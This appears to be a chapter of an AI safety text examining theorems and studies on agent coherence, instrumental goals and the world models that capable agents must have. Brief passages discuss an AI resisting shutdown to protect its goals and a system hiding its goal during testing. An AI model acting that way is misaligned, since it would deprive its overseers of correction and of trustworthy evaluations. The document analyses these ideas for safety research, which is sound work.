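However, the strength of these incentives depends on the goal. An agent that only wants to answer one question in the next minute has little reason to acquire resources such as steel. Omohundro also discussed exceptions in which a system would want to change its utility function. For example, an agent might benefit from becoming unable to give in to blackmail, because blackmailers would then leave it alone.

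These strategies also depend on the agent's abilities. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an agent that chooses actions by their predicted consequences will, other things being equal, adopt these strategies, but only those within the range of options it can search. To resist being switched off, an agent would also have to know that it is a computer with an off switch, and that its goals are less likely to be achieved once it is off. Despite its power, AIXI can't fully represent the first of these facts.

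The argument therefore implies that an agent pursuing instrumental goals must be able to predict the results of its actions, compare possible futures and represent its own situation. But we can't infer from it how the agent does these things, whether in words, in equations or in some form that people have never thought of. Nor does it imply that the agent has anything like a fear of death. The agent might protect itself because its goals would be harder to achieve if it were destroyed, just as a chess engine protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely.

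### Whether any behaviour maximises some utility function

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the theory rules out much less behaviour than it seems to. If utility can depend on the whole history of what happens, we can always find a utility function that a system maximises. We assign 1 to any history in which the system does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other history. By this standard, a robot that twitches forever is an ideal rational agent. The victim of the money pump is also one, if it values paying to swap fruit in circles.

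So we learn nothing about how a superintelligence will behave just from the claim that it will maximise expected utility. The twitching robot, for example, has no reason to acquire steel or guard its off switch. To predict instrumental goals, we also have to assume that the agent's utility function depends on the state of the world, such as how many paperclips exist, and that the agent maximises it over a long period.

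Defenders of the argument can reply that we have good reasons to add this assumption. People want AI systems that bring about results, such as working software or profitable companies, so developers will train systems to do so. Shah accepted that people might build goal-directed agents for such reasons, but argued that the prediction then depends on what people build and not on the theorem alone.

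We can also distinguish useful utility functions from trivial ones by whether they predict anything new. "It wants to win" is a short description of a chess engine, and helps us predict its play in positions we have never seen. The utility function for the twitching robot only lists what the robot does. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) similarly argues that the real test for a language model is whether its preferences extend consistently to new cases, since anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices.

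### Whether a rational agent must have complete preferences

In "There are no coherence theorems" (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without meeting the completeness condition.

Suppose someone has no preference between a career in law and a career in music. If they were indifferent, a bonus of one coin for choosing law would make them prefer law. But many people would still have no preference. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

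A trader could seemingly exploit the gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent starts with the law career and the bonus coin. It has no preference between that and music, so it may agree to swap. It also has no preference between music and law without the coin, so it may swap again. It then has the law career it started with, but not the coin.

Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. If the agent swaps law and the coin for music, it has turned down law with the coin, so it must later refuse law without the coin. The agent therefore ends up with either law and the coin or music, and still has no preference between the two careers.

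This matters for self-preservation because an agent might have a preferential gap between being switched off now and being switched off later. It would then have no reason to give anything up to get one rather than the other. Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have such preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences can still miss out on gains. Such an agent is like a committee whose members each have a veto. Two members might each block a different trade that hurts them slightly, though both would be better off if they had agreed beforehand to accept both trades. A capable agent might notice this and commit itself to filling in the gaps in its preferences. This is a reasonable worry about Thornley's proposal, but it depends on whether the agent can bind its future choices and whether it faces such trades often enough to make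 doing so worthwhile. It still doesn't show that every agent with incomplete preferences is exploitable.

### Judgements of how coherent different systems are

The formal arguments don't establish whether more capable systems are more coherent, meaning that we can better describe them as pursuing one stable set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, suspected that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, an idea he called the "hot mess theory of intelligence". People, for example, are the most intelligent animals, but they change their minds, work against themselves and pursue conflicting goals.

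To test it, he asked acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to list 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, considering how well a single fixed utility function would explain each entity's behaviour and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess". None of the raters knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

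Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed several problems with it. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. They may also have mistaken complicated goals for a lack of goals. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, for example, but do more things that we don't understand. This problem would be worse for a superintelligence, whose most sensible actions might look random to us.

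Critics also questioned whether the result makes advanced AI less dangerous. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that we should ask how much a system influences its surroundings, not how coherent it is. People may well be less coherent than many animals, but they have driven some of those animals to extinction.

### Whether errors become less consistent

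Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these judgements with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors of the study, which appeared in January 2026. It gave AI models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from run to run:

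Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, and we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The squared error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it averages 0.40. The model's average score of 0.6 is 0.4 below the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance is the remaining 0.24. The error-incoherence is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6.

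On a single pass-or-fail question, error-incoherence always equals the success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that improved from 10% to 90% on that question would seem to become much more incoherent, even though it failed far less often. Across a set of questions, error-incoherence can differ from the success rate. A model that always passes half of them and always fails the rest has a success rate of 50% but an error-incoherence of 0.

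Hägele and colleagues used this kind of calculation for programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, scoring each test that the model's code had to pass. For multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, they used a related measure based on probabilities. They also tested models on questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since overtaken.

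The clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, even though they were about as accurate as shorter ones. However, telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases. Averaging several answers also reduced it, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

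The effect of scale was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

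*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, argues that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a nearly perfect model is highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and a broken program that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. The post also disputes the evidence on scale. In one set of results for the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group.

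The critics are right that the study doesn't measure coherence of goals. A company might pursue profit for decades while making random errors in its accounts. An AI could likewise pursue one goal consistently while making random mistakes in carrying out its plans. In a reply to the post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They later revised their summary to clarify that they had measured only the make-up of errors.

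The measurement is still somewhat relevant to the argument from ideal agents. If a system were very good at achieving a goal that its developers didn't intend, we would expect it to fail their tests in a consistent way, which would show up as bias. But a system that hid its goal during testing would pass the tests, and its remaining errors could be as random as any other system's. Developers are also working hard to make AI agents reliable on long tasks, and the study can't establish whether training will remove the effect of longer reasoning.

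### Whether preferences become more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to testing the theory's conditions. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. More capable models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices among three outcomes would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models the rate was below 1%.

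Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. Larger models also valued intermediate situations more in line with the outcomes those situations were likely to lead to, as we would expect of instrumental goals. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

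These findings don't necessarily conflict with the hot mess theory, because the studies measured different things. A model can rank outcomes consistently when asked to choose and still make unpredictable errors in a long programming task.

Later studies have confirmed some of this consistency and found limits to it. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), between 95.7% and 100% of models' economic choices were transitive. But the models broke another common assumption of choice theory, that the relative odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available.

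Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, wrote a series of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers a mild version of a benefit to some alternative, it should also prefer a stronger version. When models compared the versions directly, they put them in the expected order about 97% of the time. But when they compared the versions with other outcomes, their preference rose or stayed level at every step in only about 60% of the series. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%, so coherence didn't rise steadily with size. Reasoning raised all three scores.

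This test is strict because one small dip makes a whole series fail. It can also be too generous, because a model would pass if its choices didn't depend on the differences between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80%, but its choices changed little from one version to the next. The results are therefore better evidence that preferences don't extend perfectly to new cases than evidence of which model is most coherent.

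Another possibility is that a model has several consistent rankings and switches between them. Suppose it uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

Suppose a system has three rankings, A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and picks one at random each time it makes a choice. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, so its overall preferences go in a circle even though each ranking is consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on moral dilemmas, jokes and factual comparisons. In nearly all cases, random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies, and a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. The number of rankings varied by subject; Gemma 4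 31B seemed to have one for the moral dilemmas but about three for jokes.

Chawla and colleagues stress that they describe how the models choose, not what happens inside them. Their results are compatible with low rates of cycles, because one utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment context.

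The argument from ideal agents also requires that preferences guide action. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first measured each model's preferences among outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and one utility function predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

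If the preferences worked as incentives, models should have done better work when they stood to gain an outcome they ranked highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred that work 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman told the models to make a special effort, judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models were able to do better work.

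Perhaps the models didn't believe that the sponsor existed, or were already trying as hard as they would for any prize. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty predict their actions much better than the preferences they state. So a system may have fairly stable aims in a task that its answers to hypothetical questions don't reveal. To apply the theory of rational agents to such a system, we would need to infer its utility function from its actions, then check that the same function predicts what it does next.

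## Theorems that infer internal structure from competence

The theory of rational agents starts from how consistent an agent's choices are. We can also start from how well an agent performs, and ask what any agent that performs that well must have inside it. Researchers call a proof that answers this question a selection theorem. The name comes from processes such as natural selection, AI training and market competition, which keep the agents that do well and so select for whatever good performance requires.

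In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed a research programme to find more of these proofs. The aim is to learn what an agent's parts are, how they exchange information with each other and with the world, and how they relate to the physical machinery. Wentworth counts money-pump arguments as an early example, but thinks the existing theorems have "various holes".

A reader of the essay compared the idea to a result about sorting. Ten items can come in 3,628,800 orders, and a program that sorts them by comparing two at a time has to tell all these orders apart. Each comparison has two possible results, so 21 comparisons can separate only about 2.1 million orders. Every such program therefore needs at least 22 comparisons for some lists, even if a superintelligence wrote it. Selection theorems aim for similar claims about minds.

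### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. The paper measures a regulator's success by how little uncertainty remains about the outcome. It proves that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to a given state of the system.

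To see why, suppose a regulator responds to the same state sometimes with an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes with one that leads to B. It could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. If both actions lead to the same outcome, it doesn't need both. Either way, it can do as well as possible with one action for each state.

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a "model" of the system, because each state of the system corresponds to an action. They concluded that the brain, as a regulator for survival, must learn by modelling its environment. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), their paper has over 1,700 citations, but people dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

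This definition of a model is so broad that almost anything can satisfy it. If someone keeps a room quiet by leaving the window shut whatever the traffic is doing, every state of the traffic corresponds to the same action, so the shut window counts as a model of the traffic. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. The regulator therefore never has to infer that state from evidence, which is what people usually need a model for.

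### When an agent has to remember probabilities

Wentworth repaired the theorem by changing the task. In the new task, the regulator receives information in two stages and can keep only a summary of the first-stage information. The second-stage information determines which decision the regulator faces.

For example, suppose someone reads a detailed weather forecast in the morning, writes a short note, and decides in the afternoon whether to accept a bet on rain, using only the note. If the bet is always at even odds, the note only needs to record whether rain is more likely than not. If the bet could be at any odds, the note needs to record the probability of rain, but nothing else. A note that treated 60% and 70% alike would sometimes lead to a mistake, such as when a bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 65%.

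Wentworth proved that an agent's memory must match the correct probabilities in this way if the agent decides as well as possible, has to store information between stages, stores as little as it can, and faces varied enough decisions later. A superintelligence with plenty of memory might store more than it has to. It could keep the whole forecast and work out the probability only when it needed to.

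### How an agent's choices reveal what it has learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks must have a world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of the world, because an agent can keep checking the world itself.

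The agents in the proof receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. Two numbers describe their competence:

- **Goal depth, n**, is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle. Going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher is a goal of depth 2.
- **Failure rate, δ**, limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

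Unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the proof doesn't assume that the agent's preferences are consistent. It also concerns what the agent has learned about its real environment. We can describe even a random agent as having beliefs and a utility function, but those beliefs need not be true.

Richens and colleagues recover the agent's world model by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes releases a ball. We tell it to do one of two things:

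1. Raise its left arm, then press the button ten times and get at most k balls.
2. Raise its right arm, then press the button ten times and get more than k balls.

The arm it raises reveals which result it is aiming for. We then repeat the question with different values of k. If each press has a 30% chance of releasing a ball, the chances of success are:

| k | At most k balls | More than k balls |
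|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The best possible agent raises its right arm when k is 2 or less and its left arm when k is 3 or more. It switches at 3 out of 10, so we estimate the chance of a ball at 30%. (If the chance were 60%, it would switch at 6.) An agent with a δ of 0.1 would have to make the same choices as the best possible agent. An agent with a δ of 0.4 could switch at 2 instead, because raising its left arm when k is 2 gives it a 38% chance of success, just over 60% of the best available chance. We might then estimate the chance of a ball at 20%.

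### How accurate the model has to be

Richens and colleagues proved a limit on the error in these estimates. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a button releases a ball half the time and the agent's δ is 0.1. A goal with 50 presses has a depth of 101, because each press adds two steps and raising an arm adds one. The largest possible error is:

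√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (100 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.075

The estimate must therefore be between about 42.5% and 57.5%. With 5,000 presses, n is 10,001 and the error is at most 0.75 percentage points. Making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many presses.

Even an unreliable agent has to learn a lot if its goals are long enough. An agent with a δ of 0.99 might achieve its goals only 1% as often as the best possible agent, but for goals of depth 9,001, the limit on the error would again be 0.075.

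The limit is much less informative about rare events. If the chance of a ball is one in 1,000, the error at a depth of 101 could be 0.0047, nearly five times that chance. Fifty presses would produce no balls about 95% of the time, so an agent could treat a ball as impossible and still make the right choices. A superintelligence might similarly do very well at most tasks without knowing the odds of a rare disaster.

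Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no world model if it only tries to bring about the next state. Suppose one button releases a ball 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. An agent that wants a ball now should press the first button, but it should do the same if the chances are 2% and 1%, so we can't infer either probability from its choice. The shut window works for a similar reason, since moment-to-moment control may not require predictions.

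### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of random experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. With more experience and deeper goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from about 0.17 to 0.03.

The procedure worked well even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. However, the researchers had built each agent to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, although the procedure had access only to the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a world model that an agent has, but it does not show whether an agent built without one would acquire one.

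### Random choices and average performance

The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, never acts at random, and meets the same standard on every goal. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to agents that randomise and see only part of their environment. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly.

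Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also covers such agents, and requires them to do well only on average. The proofs rest on a simple fact about bets. Suppose an agent can bet for or against an event, and one bet wins 80% of the time while the other wins 20% of the time. Its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible success rate as a share of that rate, depends on how often it makes the wrong bet:

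Regret = share of wrong bets × (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8

If the agent's regret is 0.05, it makes the wrong bet only about 7% of the time. But if the two bets win 51% and 49% of the time, an agent can always choose the worse bet and still have a regret of only 0.04. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but not that it can tell which of two almost equally likely events is more likely.

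The either-or goals are bets of this kind, so Nayebi could use them to recover the agent's world model too. The limit on the average error has one part that shrinks with more tries and another that depends on the agent's average regret. For an average regret of 0.05, the limit never falls below 0.05, however long the goals are. An agent with a good average might still do very badly at a few goals and know almost nothing about the parts of its environment that matter for them.

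### What an agent must remember

Most agents can't see the whole state of their environment. A robot can't see inside a closed box, for example. Nayebi therefore considers bets about what an agent will observe, such as whether it will see a ball if it opens the box.

These bets show which way the agent leans but not how strongly. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 60% and someone who thinks it is 90% will both bet on rain at even odds. Nayebi proves that choices between even-odds bets can leave the probabilities unknown, even when every choice is perfect. We can solve this by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, which is similar to the varied bets on rain in Wentworth's argument.

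Suppose we use ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the agent prefers the event to the 65% lottery but prefers the 75% lottery to the event, we estimate the event's probability at 70%. The typical error is at most 0.05 for an agent that always chooses correctly, and at most 0.15 for one with an average regret of 0.01.

Nayebi also proves that some tasks require memory. Suppose a robot sees someone put a ball into a box on some days and take one out on others, and the closed box looks the same afterwards. If the robot remembers what it saw, it can bet correctly 90% of the time on whether the box contains a ball. Without memory, it has to treat both kinds of day alike, so it would be right only half the time if the two are equally common. Its regret would be 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. Any agent with a much lower regret must keep some trace of what it saw.

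### Modules, regimes and emotions

Nayebi also considers agents that face several kinds of task. Suppose we test an agent on cooking and chess. If both come up often and the agent does very well overall, its memory must preserve the distinctions that matter for each. But if chess makes up only 1% of the tests, the agent could fail every chess problem and still have an average regret of 0.01.

Under the result that Nayebi calls "informational modularity", a capable agent must keep the information that each kind of task needs. Despite the name, the proof doesn't show that the agent must have separate parts for separate kinds of task, because a single network could store all of the information together.

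Some hidden conditions, or regimes, change which action is best. In some card games, for example, the players agree at the start which suit will be trumps. Two games may look the same on the table but call for different plays because different suits are trumps, so a player who wants to do well has to remember the suit. Nayebi proves that a capable agent must likewise keep track of any regime that often reverses a clear-cut bet.

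The paper describes these persistent variables as "resembling functional primitives of emotion". They are somewhat like fear, which can persist after an animal loses sight of a predator and change how it responds to the same patch of grass. Nayebi presents the resemblance as a claim about how the agent's mind is organised, and doesn't commit to any theory of emotion or claim that the agent feels anything.

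Even so, the comparison goes further than the proof supports. Remembering which suit is trumps would satisfy the theorem, but it isn't an emotion. Fear affects attention, learning and many kinds of behaviour at once, whereas the theorem requires only that information about the regime be available when a bet depends on it. An agent could store that information and consult it only when necessary.

In a post that shares the paper's title, Nayebi goes further and argues that capable agents may inevitably be conscious. Nayebi acknowledges that nobody has proved the step from these internal structures to experience. One reason Nayebi gives for accepting it is that an agent with a good world model must also have a good model of itself, since it has to predict the consequences of its own actions. A reader objected that someone could build an intelligent system and block it from thinking about itself.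 Nayebi replied that such a system would be much worse at planning.

However, the world models in these theorems predict what will follow a given action, and don't have to represent the system that chooses it. Similarly, AIXI can predict the results of its actions without representing its own computation. An agent with long plans may well need to predict its own later choices, but it could do so without any conscious experience. The theorems therefore provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

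### When two agents must draw the same distinctions

Nayebi proves that two very capable agents facing the same tasks will represent the world in the same way, in the sense that we can translate between their memories without losing anything. The proof assumes that both agents' regret is close to zero and that neither remembers any distinction the tasks don't require. For example, one agent might record rainy days as "wet" and the other as "1", but both would sort the days into the same groups.

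The condition about unnecessary distinctions is hard to meet. People remember old song lyrics and the faces of strangers, and a superintelligence might keep far more detail than any human task requires. The post predicts that robots competent at the same real-world tasks as us will necessarily have representations that match ours, but this doesn't follow if either we or the robots remember anything extra.

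Without that condition, the proof still supports a weaker claim. If a superintelligence did almost perfectly at a set of human tasks, its memory would have to preserve every distinction that clearly affects what to do in those tasks. In principle, someone could recover those distinctions from its memory, though the distinctions might be a tiny part of what it stores. The next chapter covers evidence about whether real neural networks converge.

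### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues show that someone can work out a world model from an agent's choices, but they stress that this doesn't show that the agent uses one, for example to plan. Suppose a program looks up its actions in an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. The program would never predict anything, but it would make the same choices as an agent that predicts and plans, so someone could use the either-or goals to recover the same probabilities from both.

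In Marr's terms, the theorems concern what a system's behaviour must be sensitive to, not the algorithm that produces the behaviour. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model, even if it seems to have none.

Researchers can look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model of its environment. In a game-playing network, for instance, they can look for activity that represents the positions of the pieces, change that activity, and check whether the network plays as though the pieces had moved. They can also find knowledge this way that tests with either-or goals don't detect, because an agent might understand its environment well but plan so badly that its choices don't reveal what it knows.

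An agent can also have a perfect world model in this sense without being able to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. We can describe Nayebi's example with two levers and a light. Whichever lever the agent pulls, the light comes on half the time. In one version, a hidden coin toss decides whether the light comes on, and the choice of lever makes no difference. In the other, the coin toss decides which lever turns on the light.

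Suppose the agent pulls the left lever and the light comes on. If it had pulled the right lever instead, the light would have come on in the first version but not in the second. Each action's chance of turning on the light is the same in both versions, so an agent could succeed at every task in these theorems without knowing which version is true. This shows only that the tasks don't require an agent to answer questions about what would have happened, not that a superintelligence would be bad at answering them.

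Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment than to achieve new goals in the same environment. If two things always change together, an agent might predict both correctly without knowing which causes the other. But if someone started to control one of them, the agent would need to know which is the cause to predict the other. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved that agents that adapt well to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

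### How much we can infer about a superintelligence

These theorems don't depend on how anyone builds or trains the agent, so they could apply to a superintelligence. But they make strong assumptions about the agent's environment. In the main proof by Richens and colleagues, the environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

The assumption that an agent can always return to an earlier state is especially unrealistic. The either-or goals require the agent to repeat the same action many times from the same starting point. An agent can press a button repeatedly, but people can't rerun a war or bring back an extinct species. We therefore can't use the theorem to show that a superintelligence would know the odds of each outcome of an action it could take only once.

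The size of the real world is also a problem. The simulated environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 probabilities to learn. An environment described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. An agent couldn't learn a separate probability for every action in each of them, so it would have to group similar situations and ignore most details. We can't work out from the theorem how it would do this, even though that would be a large part of how it thought.

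The theorems also apply only to agents that can pursue many different goals. An agent that only wanted paperclips might know nothing about matters that don't affect paperclips. Its instrumental goals would probably still require it to know a lot. But we couldn't recover its world model by giving it either-or goals, because it would have no reason to pursue them. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to help people check that the agents' plans are safe. This would work only if the agent tried to achieve the goals in the test.

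We can still conclude that a superintelligence that is good at long and varied tasks would have information about how its actions affect its surroundings, at least where its tasks depend on this. It would also remember past events that affect what it should do now, if it can't observe their effects directly. As with the argument from instrumental goals, we can't infer what form this information would take.

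Richens and colleagues also conclude that if an agent can't learn in advance how part of the world works, it can't be reliably good at long tasks there, however intelligent it is. It would have to learn by acting, and could learn only as fast as the world responded.

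## Constraints shared by all problem-solvers

Minds of every origin face some of the same limits, such as the speed at which the world responds, and these limits may push them towards the same ways of thinking. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used this idea to argue that people could talk to intelligent extraterrestrials who wanted to cooperate. He called his arguments "very weak" and stated them more firmly only for brevity.

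### Minsky's two principles

Minsky based his economics principle on the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. A brain consumes food and makes an animal clumsier, so the animal benefits from using the same machinery for many purposes. An animal that divides a scene into separate things can apply its whole mind to each one in turn. He concluded that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, along with ways to work out and remember procedures for reaching those goals.

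According to Marvin Minsky's sparseness principle, some ideas have no close alternatives. Anything similar to one of them is either the same idea in a different form or vastly more complicated. Any mind that tries simple ideas first will therefore find the same ones.

Minsky's evidence was a survey of Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols according to a finite set of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the machines with the simplest rules and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which is a form of counting. Minsky thought a machine that did something similar but not identical to counting would have to be much more complicated.

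Arithmetic is rigid in the same way. If we try to invent a number system without the number 4, we still need an answer for 2 + 2. If we choose 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once the system is consistent, we have only renamed the ordinary numbers. If we instead make 139 and 145 the same number, their difference of 6 becomes 0, so 4 + 5 is 3, and the system is useless for counting objects. Minsky argues that this is because there are few short sets of rules, and each has a vast number of consequences. If we change one consequence, we usually can't find another short set of rules that produces the result.

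Minsky expected intelligent aliens to form subgoals, describe things by their parts, use symbols for causes, remember similar problems, allocate scarce resources, plan, and be self-aware enough to look after their own welfare.

He also conceded that communication with aliens who had evolved far beyond us might be impossible, and that his arguments might cover only "relatively early stages of mental evolution", when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. A superintelligence could be beyond those stages. But if the argument from instrumental goals is right, it would still care about survival and control, because these help with almost any goal.

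### From arithmetic to objects, causes and goals

Minsky worked through only arithmetic, and wrote that he suspected ideas about objects, causes and goals were similar. His survey of Turing machines was also small. On a standard way of counting, there are 20,736 machines with two symbols and two states, and about 17 million with three states. The way we write the rules also affects which machines come first, and AIXI's preference for short programs has the same problem.

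He gave a separate argument for why a mind would group features into objects. A mind in a large environment can't learn about every possible situation individually. A scene with 50 features, each present or absent, has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about a quadrillion. If the mind groups the features into five objects with ten features each, it has only 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 patterns to learn.

This is a good argument that a mind needs some way to group features, but not that every mind needs ours. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 50 features into five groups of ten. Most of these would not help, because a grouping is useful only if the features in one group have little to do with those in another, but several may be useful. The best group size also depends on the mind. A system that could learn 67 million patterns could use two groups of 25, and might notice connections that we miss.

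The case for goals is even weaker. Minsky relied on the General Problem Solver, a 1950s theory in which a system makes progress on a hard problem by replacing it with easier ones. He could see "no way to prove" that every intelligent problem-solver must work this way, and argued only that nobody had found another idea as powerful. He also accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can have many variations.

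In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram instead concludes from studying simple programs that almost any program whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can do computations as sophisticated as a brain's. On this view, a storm is an alien intelligence, but we have no obvious way to ascribe purposes or intentions to it. Minsky's answer to such examples was that storms don't seem to solve the kinds of problems we think require intelligence.

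Wolfram also thinks we perceive continuous space and the laws of physics we know because we persist through time and can do only a limited amount of computation. An observer with different characteristics might experience neither. If so, sharing our world wouldn't be enough to give a superintelligence our concepts, and it might also have to share our limits.

### Limits that bind people more than machines

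Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, uses limits to explain why human and machine intelligence differ. Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, describes three:

- **Time:** a person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. The language model GPT-3 learned from so much text that someone speaking at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say it all.
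- **Computation:** each person has one brain, which they can't enlarge.
- **Communication:** people can't copy the contents of one brain into another.

Griffiths argues that these limits explain why people learn from few examples, break problems into parts, and depend on teaching, language and institutions.

This conflicts with the first item on Minsky's list. Griffiths writes that forming subgoals is "not a necessary part of intelligence", because a system with enough computation could plan all the way to its final goal. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take about 50 moves, using subgoals such as completing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 moves are always enough, but Griffiths notes that the shortest solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic table. Similarly, experts at the board game Go have found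 some AI moves alien because they couldn't see their purpose.

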